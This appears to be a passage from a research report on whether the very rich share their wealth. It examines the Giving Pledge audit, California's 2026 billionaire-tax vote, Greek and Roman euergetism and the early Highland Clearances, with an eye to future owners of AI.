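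About one in eight American billionaires had signed the Giving Pledge by 2025. Signers are presumably more generous than the average billionaire, since they chose to join. If their promises are unreliable, promises from people less interested in giving are unlikely to be more reliable.

### The 2025 audit

The organisers do not check whether signers keep the pledge, so Collins and colleagues tried to. They identified gifts using foundation tax returns, press reports and donors' own statements, and focused on the 57 American signers from 2010, counting each couple or family as one signer. By 2025 those signers fell into four groups.

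| What had happened to the 57 signers of 2010 | Number |
|---|---|
| Alive and still billionaires | 32 |
| Alive, but below $1 billion largely because of their giving | 7 |
| Alive, but below $1 billion largely because they lost money or left their companies | 4 |
| Dead | 14 |

The 32 who were still billionaires had a combined $908 billion, 283% more than in 2010, or 166% more after inflation. Only three were poorer than when they signed. They had given away 17.8% of their wealth, which had still grown by about 9.4% a year after that giving. These figures are close to those for the woman who gives 2% a year.

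To measure whether a living signer had fulfilled the Pledge, Collins and colleagues used the same calculation as in the example:

share given = gifts / (gifts + current wealth)

A pledge counted as fulfilled if the signers had given away at least half of their wealth, measured as what they had given plus what they had left. Only one of the 32 pledges met that standard. Laura and John Arnold had given $4.76 billion and had $2.93 billion left, so they had given 62%. The signers of the other 31 would have had to give another $367 billion to reach half.

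This measure favors donors by counting gifts to their own foundations as money given. But it also compares the value of gifts when they were made with the donor's fortune today, which makes people who gave early look less generous. The venture capitalist John Doerr and his wife Anne put $34 million, largely in shares of companies such as Google and Amazon, into their foundation. The shares rose so much that the foundation has made an estimated $583 million in grants, but the measure counts only the original $34 million, or 0.3% of the Doerrs' wealth.

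The count also omits anonymous gifts and most gifts through donor-advised funds. It includes only people who are still billionaires, so it leaves out the seven who gave away so much that they no longer are. The finding that one signer in 32 has kept the promise therefore makes the group look worse than it is.

Signers who have died are a better test, because they can no longer decide to give more. Collins and colleagues found 22 American signers, counting those who signed in any year, who had died without leaving a spouse who had also signed. They judged that eight had fulfilled the Pledge and 13 had not, which leaves one unaccounted for. On average the 22 had given away 43% of their wealth, though some of their estates were still unsettled.

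These figures are less reliable than they look. Collins and colleagues put the combined wealth at death of all 22 at $43.4 billion, but put the wealth of just the 14 among them who signed in 2010 at $59 billion. These can't both be right. Their formula for pledgers who have died is also puzzling. As they describe it, a bequest counts both as a gift and as part of the final fortune, so a man who gave nothing in his life and left his entire estate to charity would score only 50%. They can't have applied it that way to the hotel heir Barron Hilton. He died with an estimated $4.5 billion and gave $3.6 billion in his lifetime and by bequest, which would come to 44%, but they credit him with 77% and count him among the eight.

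The Institute for Policy Studies is on the political left and campaigns for higher taxes on the rich and stricter rules for foundations. Collins and colleagues call the Pledge "unfulfilled, unfulfillable, and not our ticket to a fairer, better future". But they have published their data, and their main finding doesn't depend on their politics. Nearly all the original signers who are still billionaires got richer, and few have come close to giving half.

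The best defence of the Pledge is that signers have until death to keep it, and may do so in a will, so a low score in 2025 doesn't mean that a living signer has broken it. This defence is fair, but it also means that no living signer can be shown to have failed.

### From Chuck Feeney to Larry Ellison

Chuck Feeney made his money from duty-free shops and gave away all $8 billion of it. His foundation, the Atlantic Philanthropies, spent the last of its money and closed in 2020, and he lived in a modest apartment in San Francisco until he died in 2023. Of the 22 Pledge signers who have died, only Feeney gave away everything while alive. This met the standard of the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie, who held that the rich should give away their fortunes before they die. Lichtenberg (2026) observes in *'The man who dies rich dies disgraced'* that the Pledge falls short of that standard, because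 it lets signers keep their money until death.

Scott signed in 2019, soon after her divorce, and promised to keep giving "until the safe is empty". She gave $7.2 billion in 2025, which brought her total to $26 billion in more than 2,700 gifts, according to Lake (2026). Her divorce settlement was worth $38 billion, and in June 2026 she still had nearly $37 billion because Amazon's shares had risen so much. Under the audit's formula she has given about 41%, so she would still be marked as not having fulfilled the Pledge, even though she is one of the fastest givers in the world.

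Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, signed the Giving Pledge in 2010. Collins and colleagues estimate that he has given a little over $1 billion. His fortune was $162 billion when they wrote. At least $211 million went directly to charities, mostly to a medical research centre named after him. He reportedly spent about the same amount on a Japanese-style villa. Ellison has said little about his plans and may or may not leave most of his fortune to charity.

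Other signers also have thin public records of giving. John Paul DeJoria, a founder of the tequila company Patrón, is worth roughly $3 billion. He gave his foundation $50 million in 2018, the year he sold Patrón, and Collins and colleagues found no later gifts to it.

A billionaire can also give away most of a fortune without signing the Pledge. Fortune (2026) reported that the investor George Soros never joined but has given away 76% of his fortune, more than $32 billion.

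These people faced the same tax law, and most of them made the same promise, so the differences in their giving must come largely from their own values and plans. That is encouraging in the case of Feeney and Scott, who gave far more than any outside pressure required. It also means that outside pressure was too weak to make the others give much.

### The Pledge loses some of its shine

Only reputation holds signatories to the Pledge, so it is weaker when the people whose opinion matters to them stop admiring it. In 2026 the investor Peter Thiel called it an "Epstein-adjacent fake boomer club", a reference to Gates's ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, for which Gates had apologised to his foundation's staff in February. In June, Fortune reported that Musk, who signed the Pledge in 2012, had said that Scott's giving was making the world a worse place.

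Buffett also distanced himself from Gates. In 2006 he had promised the Gates Foundation annual gifts for life. He paused them in June 2026 as the Epstein investigation continued (Lake, 2026), and ended them in July after giving a total of $48 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He sent the money to his family's foundations instead, so it still went to charity. But the Gates Foundation's work for the world's poorest people lost its largest outside donor because of a scandal that had nothing to do with them.

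There is no sign of a mass departure from the Pledge. Collins and colleagues counted 256 signers in 2025, and the organisation still claims more than 250. It does not list people who have left, but there are hints that some have. The Giving Pledge's *Fact Sheet* (2026) for May included Slovenia among 31 countries, but by July Slovenia was no longer listed.

In an earlier, well-documented case, the Giving Pledge removed the businessman Denny Sanford in 2023 after a criminal investigation that ended without charges. He was still the 14th-largest American donor of 2025 (Fortune, 2026).

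However, Fore (2026), in *Philanthropy leader at Warren Buffett and Bill Gates' Giving Pledge*, reports that many heirs are urging their parents to give faster. The Pledge has a group for signers' children and grandchildren, with more than 300 members. Billionaires' giving may depend partly on whether they hear more from Thiel or from their own children.

### Giving late or not at all

Buffett died on 1 December 2026, aged 96. According to *What will happen to Warren Buffett's fortune?* (Hanson, 2026), he had promised more than 99% of his fortune to charity and had given at least $66 billion. He still had about $160 billion. Under the audit's formula, he had given 29% and so failed to keep the Pledge. Once his shares reach the family foundations, he will have given nearly all of his fortune and become one of the Pledge's great successes.

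He changed his plan for the money twice in his last two years (Lichtenberg 2026, *Warren Buffett changed the giving plan for his $160 billion fortune twice*). In 2024 he said that his three children would have about ten years after his death to give it away, and would have to agree unanimously on where it went. In July 2026 he said instead that the shares would go to four family foundations by the end of 2034. In his 2010 letter he had wanted everything spent within ten years of his estate being settled, but the new deadline is only for handing over the shares, and the foundations could hold the money for much longer.

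Paul Allen's estate was slower still. He signed in 2010 and died in 2018 with about $20 billion, having given away $2 billion. Nearly $1 billion more went to his foundation after his death, and in 2025 Collins and colleagues could not tell whether his sister, who manages the estate, would give away enough to fulfil his pledge. The $3.1 billion for science and technology followed later that year, seven years after he died. These gifts add up to a little over a quarter of his fortune. The rest may follow, but until it does, no one can tell from his record whether he meant to give it.

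The 32 original signers of the Giving Pledge who are still billionaires had given 17.8% of their wealth, compared with 4.6% for the Forbes 400. The two figures come from different methods, and the first counts money that is still in foundations. Buffett and the Gateses account for more than half of the signers' gifts, and without them the share drops to roughly 12%. Even so, signers seem to give more than other billionaires, though the Pledge may not be the reason. Buffett, for example, had promised away his fortune four years before it existed. Signing is better evidence that people already wanted to give than that they will give half of their wealth.

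Most of the evidence that would settle whether living signers will keep the pledge is in their wills, which are private and which they can rewrite at any time. A signer who intends to leave everything to charity can have the same record for forty years as one who intends to leave it all to her sons. Both may sincerely tell interviewers that they plan to be generous, and either may change her mind in the last month of her life.

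This uncertainty matters more for a family without work than for a university, which can wait for a bequest, because the family needs money every month. The wait could be very long if AI greatly lengthened its owners' lives. Gifts at death also depend on an outside constraint, since courts must be willing to enforce a will against disappointed heirs.

Buffett's pledge letter, *My Philanthropic Pledge* (Buffett, 2010), is more hopeful. He wrote that by giving away 99% of his wealth, "my family and I will give up nothing we need or want". He thought that ordinary people who go without a dinner out to put money in a collection plate sacrificed more. Most of the other people who could have said the same about their own wealth have so far kept nearly all of it.

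## The 2026 California vote on taxing billionaires

People who sign the Giving Pledge still decide how much to give, when and to whom. A tax takes those decisions away. In November 2026 Californians voted on a tax that only billionaires would have paid, and the campaign against it shows how some of the main owners of AI companies react when sharing is compulsory.

### A one-time tax and a lasting ban

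Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time tax of 5% on the net worth of billionaires living in California on 1 January 2026. It would generally have excluded real estate, pensions and retirement accounts, and billionaires could have spread the payments over five years at extra cost, according to the official voter guide (California Secretary of State, *Imposes One-Time Tax on Certain Taxpayers*). Health care would have received 90% of the money, and the rest would have gone to education, food assistance and the cost of running the tax.

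The sponsor was SEIU-UHW, a union of health care workers. It said the tax would raise $100 billion, about as much as it expected California to lose in federal health funding over five years. The state's legislative analyst was more cautious and predicted "tens of billions of dollars".

Opponents put a rival measure, Proposition 42, on the same ballot. The California Secretary of State's *Prohibits New State Personal Property Taxes and Certain Retroactive State Taxes* explains that the measure bans new state taxes on owning shares, savings and other personal property, and restricts retroactive taxes. If both measures had passed and Proposition 42 had won more votes, the courts could have blocked the billionaire tax.

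Voters rejected Proposition 40, the billionaire tax, by 52.8% to 47.2%, according to the count reported on 9 November in *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (Hwang, 2026). They narrowly approved Proposition 42, according to *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (ABC News, 2026), and state lawmakers cannot override this ban. The union says it may try again in 2028, but voters would first have to undo or replace the ban.

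### Who paid, who left and who didn't mind

Hwang reports that billionaires spent $378 million to defeat the tax. That figure appears to cover spending on three measures, based on donor lists from the state's campaign finance regulator, FPPC (2026). A committee called Building a Better California gave $158.5 million to the campaign against Proposition 40 and $159.2 million to the campaign for Proposition 42. It gave another $59 million to Proposition 41, which required audits of programmes funded by certain new taxes and could also have blocked Proposition 40. The union's side raised about $32 million, nearly all from the union.

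Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, was the largest funder, giving the committee $102 million. He had set it up with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, according to Michigan Public (2026). Mission Local (2026) reported that in August the venture capitalist John Doerr added $7.5 million and the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen $10 million. *Meet the venture capital and crypto billionaires quietly bankrolling the fight* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that Peter Thiel gave $3 million to a business group's committee that helped fund the opposition.

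Some billionaires also moved away. The union announced its plan in October 2025, which left them a little over two months before the residency date. Six of the state's 214 billionaires reportedly left in time, according to *Only 6 billionaires left California over its proposed wealth tax* (Munis, 2026). They were Brin, Thiel, Google's other founder Larry Page, the former Uber chief Travis Kalanick, the car loan magnate Don Hankey and the film director Steven Spielberg, whose representative said he had long planned to live nearer his family. Together they would have owed about $27 billion, most of it from Page ($13 billion) and Brin (about $12 billion).

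A few billionaires accepted the tax. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the AI chipmaker Nvidia, told Bloomberg Television in January 2026 that he was fine with it. Tom Steyer, a former hedge fund manager who ran for governor, said the tax "doesn't go far enough", according to Good Morning America's *Proposed 'billionaire tax' in California spurs controversy and heavy spending* (2026). But neither man appears among the top contributors to the campaign for it. Billionaires who opposed the tax spent far more promoting their view than those willing to pay it did.

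### What the spending could save

Political spending is a gamble, because the tax might have failed anyway. A donor who spends *s* to avoid a tax of *T* saves money on average if the spending raises the chance of defeat by more than *s*/*T*.

| Who is paying | Spent | Tax at stake | Increase in the chance of defeat needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| All billionaires, on the union's estimate | $378 million | $100 billion | 0.4 percentage points |
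| All billionaires, if the tax raised only $40 billion | $378 million | $40 billion | 0.9 points |
| Brin, if he owed the tax | $102 million | $13 billion | 0.8 points |
| Brin, if he had a one-in-ten chance of owing it | $102 million | $1.3 billion on average | 7.8 points |

The $13 billion figure comes from Rogelberg's *Google co-founder Sergey Brin has now spent $100 million*, and is higher than Munis's because Brin's fortune had grown. The last row accounts for his move to Nevada, which state records now list as his residence. If the courts accepted that he had left in time, he would have owed nothing. He may have spent the money anyway because he expected the courts to rule against him, worried about later taxes, or cared about what happened to California after he left.

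For the group as a whole, the spending made financial sense even if it had only a tiny effect. Self-interest could therefore explain it, but so could a sincere belief that the tax would ruin California. Brin's history makes a purely civic motive less likely. According to Hase's *Silicon Valley Donors Poured $194M Into California Politics*, he had spent nothing on California elections for more than 15 years until this tax seemed likely to reach the ballot.

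### The case against the tax

Many people and groups who were not billionaires opposed the tax, including Governor Gavin Newsom, the California Teachers Association, the state's medical association and Planned Parenthood. ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026) reports a poll of voters in which about six in ten people with household incomes of $100,000 or more opposed the tax, though hardly any of them could have expected to pay it.

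Their main worry was that rich people would leave, though the billionaires who warned of this were themselves deciding whether to go. The top 1% of earners pay nearly half of California's personal income tax, so the state would lose a lot of revenue if even a few of them left. Stanford economists estimated that the state would end up $25 billion worse off, a figure that the Hoover Institution's *PROP 40* also uses. The legislative analyst expected to lose less than $1 billion a year in income tax from billionaires. At that rate, the losses would take decades to cancel out the tens of billions raised. That estimate left out taxes from companies that future founders might start elsewhere, so the losses may be larger.

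Another objection, made by the businessman Mark Cuban, was that founders can be billionaires on paper with little cash, and that nobody knows exactly what shares in a private company are worth. Emmanuel Saez, a Berkeley economist who co-wrote an expert report supporting the tax, replied that such founders could defer the tax and pay 5% of whatever they later took out of the business. If the company failed, they would owe nothing. The problem hardly applies to Brin, whose Google shares have a daily market price.

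Opponents also complained that the measure had no safeguards against waste and would pay for permanent needs with temporary money. They distrusted its sponsor, a health workers' union, because nine-tenths of the proceeds would go to health care. The teachers pointed out that the tax bypassed the rules guaranteeing schools a share of state revenue. The legislature could amend the measure without another public vote, so opponents warned that legislators might later extend the tax to people who were not billionaires.

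These are reasonable criticisms of Proposition 40, but they don't explain Proposition 42. Someone who dislikes one-time taxes should prefer a permanent one, and Proposition 42 bans both. Someone worried about waste could have settled for audits. The committee may have chosen a broad ban because it was a good way to block Proposition 40 and because protecting everyone's savings was easier to sell to voters than protecting billionaires. Still, its donors paid for a rule that will restrict even well-designed future taxes.

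### Donors who want to choose

Someone who wants to give on her own terms would naturally raise some of these objections. Complaints about waste and the union concern who would spend the money, and a donor can choose someone she trusts. The difficulty of valuing private shares is a practical problem, which she could get around by giving the shares themselves, as donors often do with their own foundations. Brin objected more broadly, saying that his family had fled socialism in the Soviet Union and that he didn't want California "to end up in the same place". That is an objection to compulsion, and someone who holds it could still give any amount voluntarily.

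The Giving Pledge offers a way to test how much these reasons explain. Suppose a signer has $10 billion and means to give away half. The tax would cost her $500 million, but she could take it out of the $5 billion she had promised to charity and still keep $5 billion for her family. If she intends to honour the Pledge, the tax would only move a tenth of her giving from causes she chose to health care for Californians. She might still fight it because she thinks her own causes do more good or that the tax would damage the state. If she never expected to give half, the tax would leave less money for her and her heirs.

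Doerr signed the Pledge in 2010 and helped pay for the campaign against the tax. Based on the audit of the Pledge, he and his wife have roughly $11 billion, so they might have owed about $570 million. That is about as much as their foundation has granted in its whole history, but they would have had no say in where the tax money went. Steyer has also signed the Pledge, yet he thought the tax was too small, so signing is evidently a poor predictor of willingness to be taxed.

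Mark Zuckerberg, another signer, is harder to classify. California Secretary of State records show that in 2020 a committee run by the advocacy arm of his and Priscilla Chan's philanthropy reported $12.7 million in contributions for a measure to raise taxes on commercial property. Reuters' *Meta strikes deal to keep Zuckerberg in California after wealth tax concerns* (2026) reported that he warned in 2026 that he might leave California if the billionaire tax passed. He then agreed to stay for eight years after Meta offered a deal to help him pay. According to Sinkewicz's *Meta agrees to let Mark Zuckerberg remain in California* (2026), the deal involved non-voting shares and would have let him pay the tax without losing his ownership stake. He had missed the January deadline, so leaving would probably not have saved him from this tax. His main concern seems to have been keeping control of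 Meta, which fits his choice to do most of his giving through a company he controls.

Rich donors sometimes support public spending. Gary Michelson, a surgeon and inventor, put $45 million into the campaign for a measure on the same ballot that would have the state borrow money for immunology research, a cause he had picked. Taxpayers would repay the debt.

For a family without work, a tax is a more dependable source of money than a gift. A donor with excellent judgement might do more good per dollar than the state of California, but she can also stop giving or switch to another cause. Under Proposition 40, billionaires would have owed the money whether or not they liked the people it helped.

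### The tax that billionaires left alone

In the same election, Californians voted for Proposition 3, to indefinitely extend a higher tax rate on individual incomes above about $371,000. No committee opposing it raised the $1 million needed to appear on the FPPC's lists. The teachers' association, which had opposed the billionaire tax, put $60.5 million into the campaign for Proposition 3.

The rich did not fight every tax aimed at them. Proposition 3 renewed rates they were already paying, and the money went to schools and health care, which suggests that they can get used to compulsory sharing. But it also threatened their wealth much less than Proposition 40 did, because income tax doesn't apply to gains on unsold shares. Many technology founders had supported taxes like Proposition 3 in the 2017 survey. The contrast between the two campaigns fits the idea that the rich tolerate a tax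 less when more of their own wealth is at stake, though Proposition 40 was also new, untested and easier to criticise.

Opponents who objected to Proposition 40's design could have funded a tax on the rich that they preferred, as the teachers did. The big funders of the campaign against Proposition 40 did not fund such an alternative. None of them is among Proposition 3's top contributors, and neither of the measures they put on the ballot to counter Proposition 40 would have raised money for health care. Building a Better California did give $7 million to two housing measures, about 2% of what it spent on the three tax measures.

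Nobody knows whether the tax would have passed without the billionaires' money. They outspent the union by more than ten to one, but they also had a popular cause in retirement savings and the support of a Democratic governor. They still could not ignore the voters. They had to spend hundreds of millions of dollars to make their case, and the result would have been reversed if about three in every hundred voters had switched sides.

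They also had reasons to stay in California, where many of their engineers live. An owner whose AI systems did the engineering could leave more easily, and a government that wanted to tax him would have less to offer him in return.

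## Benefactors of Greek and Roman cities

Paying a tax like Proposition 40 brings no public honours, but many ancient cities publicly honoured rich people for funding warships, plays, baths, games and grain. Historians call the voluntary part of this giving euergetism, from the Greek for doing good deeds. It lasted for centuries, so it is useful evidence of how much the desire for esteem can lead the rich to give.

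### Compulsory duties in Athens

In the fifth and fourth centuries BC, Athens made its richest residents pay directly for public services, through duties called liturgies. One man might have to equip and command a warship for a year. This could cost 6,000 drachmas (a talent of silver), when a skilled workman earned one or two drachmas a day. Another man paid for a festival chorus, in competition with other sponsors, and could put up a monument if his chorus won.

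A man who thought that someone richer had escaped a duty could challenge him to take it over or swap estates. If the other man refused both, a court decided which of them should pay. Suppose a man with five talents challenged a neighbour who claimed to have only four. If the neighbour was telling the truth, he stood to gain a talent by swapping, so a refusal suggested that he was hiding money. Historians disagree about how often anyone swapped, but the threat helped a city without good tax records to find its richest men. Opponents of Proposition 40 objected that nobody knows exactly what a private fortune is worth, and the threat of a swap got round that problem too.

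Some rich Athenians spent more than they had to. In a speech by Lysias, who wrote speeches for people with cases in court, one of them admits he did this so that the jurors, who were ordinary citizens, would give him a better hearing if he was ever in trouble.

In emergencies the city also asked for voluntary gifts. Willing citizens stood up in the assembly and named a sum, while the others kept quiet or slipped out. Officials displayed the names and amounts on tablets until the donors paid, whereas the Giving Pledge publishes no such record of unpaid promises.

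### Opramoas and his seventy documents

Under the Roman Empire, rich men who sat for life dominated the councils of most Greek cities. A councillor needed a fortune of at least 100,000 sesterces, according to Zuiderhoek's *Citizens, elites and benefactors* (2006). That was 25,000 denarii, at a time when a legionary earned about 300 denarii a year.

Opramoas, a landowner and office-holder from the small town of Rhodiapolis in what is now southern Turkey, is one of the best-documented benefactors. He gave more than a million denarii to at least 30 cities in the second century AD, according to Kokkinia's *Large Epigraphic Dossiers and Euergetism in Roman Asia Minor*. The table compares his largest gifts, as listed in Livius' *Opramoas of Rhodiapolis*, with two smaller ones that Kokkinia describes.

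| Gift | Denarii | Multiple of a councillor's minimum fortune |
|---|---|---|
| All of Opramoas's gifts | over 1,000,000 | over 40 |
| Opramoas to the city of Myra | 100,000 | 4 |
| Opramoas to the city of Tlos | 80,000 | 3.2 |
| Salutaris to Ephesus, as a fund | 20,000 | 0.8 |
| Iason to Myra, promised for its theatre | 10,000 | 0.4 |

Much of Opramoas's money went to repairing buildings after an earthquake in about 141. He also provided food for the poor and dowries for girls. An inscription in the city of Xanthos, probably about him, records an offer to pay for the schooling of all the citizens' children.

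In return, he claimed citizenship in every city of the region. The cities' league voted him honours that were among its highest and that it had to renew every year, according to *New Inscriptions from Choma in northern Lykia*. A Roman governor once blocked his honours, probably because a rival had complained. The league and the city of Xanthos appealed to the emperor, who overruled the governor.

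By then, Kokkinia writes, the league had run out of honours to give Opramoas. The only one he still lacked was a letter of praise from the emperor. He got one only after three decrees, an earthquake and an embassy, and it was brief and unenthusiastic. The letter still had a prominent place on his tomb, a building of about 8 by 7 metres. In *Opramoas*, Kokkinia counts 70 documents about him on its walls.

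Other donors got their honours more cheaply. In 104 Vibius Salutaris promised Ephesus 20,000 denarii and 31 statuettes to carry in processions. He kept two of the statuettes until he died. He also kept the 20,000 denarii and paid the city 1,800 a year, as if it were interest on a loan. The city covered a wall of its theatre with documents about the gift. Many were too high up to read, but his name and career were easy to see on 29 statue bases. A modern donor who announces a large gift and then keeps control of the money in her own foundation makes a similar bargain.

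### A few percent of income

Zuiderhoek collected records of more than 500 gifts from inscriptions in Asia Minor, roughly modern Turkey. In the book chapter *The size and nature of gifts* (Zuiderhoek, 2009), he estimates that gifts came to a small percentage of the elite's yearly income, even though he based the estimate partly on some of the largest gifts known. Masunaga (2012), in a review of the book titled *Arjan Zuiderhoek, The Politics of Munificence in the Roman Empire*, gives the figure as about 3 to 5%.

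If the elite's property earned 6% a year, giving 5% of their income meant giving 0.3% of their wealth. The lifetime giving of the Forbes 400 rose by $32 billion in the year to 2025, about 0.5% of their wealth. On this very rough comparison, ancient elites as a class were no more generous than the richest Americans are now.

Opramoas must have been an exception. Nobody knows how rich he was, but he almost certainly gave much more than 5% of his income. If he gave his million denarii over 20 years and that was only 5% of his income, he would have needed a fortune of nearly 17 million denarii, more than three times what historians usually estimate for Pliny the Younger, a wealthy Roman senator.

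Zuiderhoek calculates that a typical city could have paid its normal expenses without these gifts, from tolls, market dues, land and other revenue. Many donors to public buildings paid only for decoration, repairs or a few columns. Kuhn (2011), in another review titled *Arjan Zuiderhoek, The Politics of Munificence in the Roman Empire*, quotes his conclusion that benefactors supplied the "icing" on the cake of civic life. Historians used to think that cities depended on the gifts, and Rogers, in *The Gift and Society in Roman Asia*, describes benefactors as making key parts of city life possible, including festivals, baths and emergency grain.

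Masunaga objects that Zuiderhoek's typical city is a model and that Zuiderhoek doesn't show that any real city matched it. But even if some cities relied on donors more than Zuiderhoek thinks, most of their people lived on their own earnings, whereas people without work would need gifts large enough to live on.

### Pleasure or politics?

The French historian Paul Veyne made euergetism a major subject with *Le pain et le cirque* (1976), translated as *Bread and Circuses*. He thought the rich gave mainly because they enjoyed their superiority and wanted to display it. On his account, a man who felt born to lead his city expressed this by giving, much as he did by living in a grand house. He did not need to buy the people's obedience, because nobody seriously threatened his position.

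Zuiderhoek's explanation is political. Giving reached its peak around the middle of the second century, when the gap between rich and poor citizens was growing and a few families were taking over city government. These cities still had a strong tradition that citizens were equals, so such families had to justify their power. Zuiderhoek uses the political theorist David Beetham's three conditions for legitimate power:

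- The rulers follow established rules. Roman law supplied these by setting out who could sit on a council.
- Rulers and ruled share beliefs that justify the rules. Inscriptions praised donors for their virtue, and only the rich could afford to prove their virtue by giving.
- The ruled show that they consent. Citizens did this when they voted for a statue or cheered a donor in public.

Rich men had a reason to give rather than just enjoy the political calm that others paid for, because the statues went to those who gave. High death rates also kept bringing new families into the elite, and Zuiderhoek suggests that these families were especially keen to prove that they belonged.

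*Benefactors and the polis* (2022), a review of an essay collection on the subject, objects that Veyne does not explain why benefactors gave and that Zuiderhoek explains their giving too neatly by its usefulness to the elite. The reviewer thinks that cities got most of their public goods from semi-compulsory duties like those in Athens, and that gifts were an extra that let competitive rich men stand out. In this account, donors and citizens kept to the arrangement because it was the easiest course for everyone.

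If Veyne is right, the rich might keep giving to people who depend on them but have no power over them, as long as they enjoy being benefactors. Zuiderhoek's theory implies that the rich would give less once they no longer needed those people's consent.

Events in the third century fit Zuiderhoek's theory better. Recorded gifts fell sharply from about 220, when the imperial government was taking more direct control of the cities. Zuiderhoek argues that keeping the peace locally then mattered less to the elite, so gifts lost much of their purpose.

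However, much else was changing. *Government Centralization in Late Second and Third Century A.D. Asia Minor* suggests that a plague had reduced the number of people who could pay rents and taxes, which threatened the incomes of both the elite and the state. Some donors may have had less to give. People also put up fewer inscriptions of every kind in the third century, although Zuiderhoek uses archaeological evidence to argue that the changes in giving were real.

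### Gifts for citizens

*On the Political Sociology of the Imperial Greek City* (Zuiderhoek, 2008) describes how donors handed out money by rank. At Sillyon, in southern Asia Minor, councillors and members of the council of elders got the most per head. A privileged group of assembly members got less, and ordinary citizens got even less. Members of trade associations usually received more than other ordinary citizens.

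Roman officials could be suspicious of donors who gave to too many people. As a governor in northern Asia Minor, Pliny the Younger wrote to the emperor Trajan about rich men who handed out money at weddings and other celebrations. He did not object to gifts to councillors, but some donors also invited a thousand or more common people. Pliny thought this looked like corruption, and Trajan agreed.

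Poor citizens could use the baths, watch the games and share in many handouts. But they received these things because they were citizens, and rich citizens often got more. Some gifts did go to people in need, such as Opramoas's food and dowries. Zuiderhoek (2021), in *Benefactors and the Poleis in the Roman Empire*, also notes that donors in the Roman period increasingly included non-citizens and gave to cities other than their own. Even so, he thinks the gifts did little to raise most people's standard of living.

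The tenants and slaves on the donors' estates fared worst, although their work produced much of the money. Most of the gifts went to townspeople, who knew the rich mainly as officials, customers and benefactors. Evidently, people did not earn gifts by being useful workers.

Townspeople were useful to donors in a different way, because they could grant or refuse public honour. Donors often had to announce their gifts in the popular assembly and negotiate the details with it. Assemblies could be noisy and frightening, and the one at Ephesus once refused to honour a benefactor. Unrest might also bring in the Roman authorities, which local elites badly wanted to avoid. Slaves on distant farms could not vote in the assembly, or praise or shame their owners in the theatre.

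### How bishops made the poor visible

In *Poverty and Leadership in the Later Roman Empire* (2002), the historian Peter Brown describes how giving changed as the empire became Christian. The old civic model had divided people into citizens and outsiders. Bishops encouraged Christians to see people as rich or poor instead, and to give to people because they were poor, whether or not they were citizens. In the late fourth century Basil, the bishop of Caesarea in Asia Minor, built a large complex outside the city to care for the poor and the sick.

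Brown attributes this to more than compassion. Emperors gave the church and its clergy privileges, including tax exemptions, and expected them to look after the poor in return. Bishops also gained authority from giving, as the councillors had. A bishop known as a "lover of the poor" had a claim to lead his city that did not depend on the old council.

Rich people still found ways to give to their cities. *Benefactors and the polis* mentions "lithomania", a satirical term from early Byzantine times for bishops who were too fond of putting up buildings.

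For someone with nothing, the change was still an enormous improvement, because need was now a reason to be given something. Preachers also told donors that God saw their gifts and would reward them in heaven. Giving for that reward is not internalized concern by this report's definition, but it doesn't require the recipient to have a vote or a voice. The promise of reward motivates only donors who believe in it.

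### An audience worth impressing

Opramoas may have been kind, but euergetism did not depend on kindness. A donor who cared nothing for his fellow citizens could still have given them a bathhouse because he wanted a statue. This is hopeful for people who might depend on AI owners, because owners who want admiration are probably easier to find than owners who love strangers.

Owners of AI might also still want admiration when they no longer need human labour. Ancient donors wanted applause from townspeople who mostly did not work for them. An AI owner could afford to give far more than a bathhouse, and would perhaps compete with other owners to be the most generous.

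But AI owners might care less about what the public thinks of them. Ancient donors lived among the people they gave to and faced them in the assembly. An AI owner could live far away and care only about the esteem of other owners, who might not admire sharing. Even an owner who wanted the public's admiration might do whatever got the most attention, and regular monthly payments would soon stop attracting much.

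The citizens' praise was also valuable because they could withhold it. When the people of Prusa, a city in Asia Minor, called their councillors "saviours" and "nourishers", the councillors knew that the same assembly could turn on them. People who depended on an owner of AI for their food could not safely turn on her. They would have to praise her whatever she gave, so she might come to value their praise less.

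## Highland chiefs and the tenants they no longer needed

Chiefs in the Scottish Highlands provided for people because they needed soldiers and, later, labourers, whereas benefactors of Greek and Roman cities gave to people whose applause they wanted. By the 1820s many chiefs needed neither soldiers nor labourers. In the Highland Clearances, between about 1760 and 1860, landlords moved or evicted many thousands of tenants, mostly to make room for sheep. The Clearances are the closest historical case to people becoming economically superfluous. The landlords' need for people fell, rose and fell again, so we can see how they behaved each time it changed.

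### Land in return for armed men

For centuries the government in Edinburgh could not keep order in the Highlands, and a chief's safety depended on how many men he could bring to a fight. He gave his clansmen protection and land to farm. They paid him rent, mostly in goods, and fought for him when he called. The duties of noblesse oblige, the idea that people of rank owe something to those below them, were therefore one side of a bargain. A chief who drove his people away would have had fewer men the next time he was attacked.

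The chief also had little else to spend his wealth on. *Debating the Highland Clearances* (Richards, 2007) describes Adam Smith's complaint that Highlanders' produce went on "rustic hospitality at home" when they could have traded it. But a chief who couldn't easily sell his oatmeal may have given up little by feeding it to his followers.

Clansmen believed that they had a permanent right to rent land in the clan's territory, called dùthchas in Gaelic. Scottish law never recognised this right. The chief legally owned the land, and most of his tenants held their farms for a year at a time. He needed only a writ from the local sheriff court to evict them, according to Devine (1987), a leading historian of the Highlands. On some estates a third to a half of the people were sub-tenants with even weaker claims. The difference between custom and law mattered little as long as chiefs wanted as many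 men as possible.

Life under this bargain was already hard before the clearances. Devine describes the region as very poor, even by Scottish standards, and often short of food.

### Chiefs become landlords

From 1609 the crown made chiefs report to Edinburgh every year and made the richer ones educate their heirs in the Lowlands. City life was expensive, and chiefs began to think of themselves as landlords. War repeatedly slowed this change by making armed followers valuable again. At Culloden in 1746, the government's army crushed the last rebellion in support of the exiled Stuart kings. Parliament then abolished the chiefs' hereditary courts, and chiefs no longer had much use for private armies.

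Devine calls the defeat an essential precondition for the clearances, but warns against treating it as the main cause. Major changes began only about twenty years later, when Britain's growing towns were buying more Highland cattle, wool and fish. Some landlords had started before the defeat. Cameron (2015), in *The Highland Clearances*, notes that the second Duke of Argyll began letting farms to the highest bidder in 1737, though his successor returned to more traditional ways in 1743.

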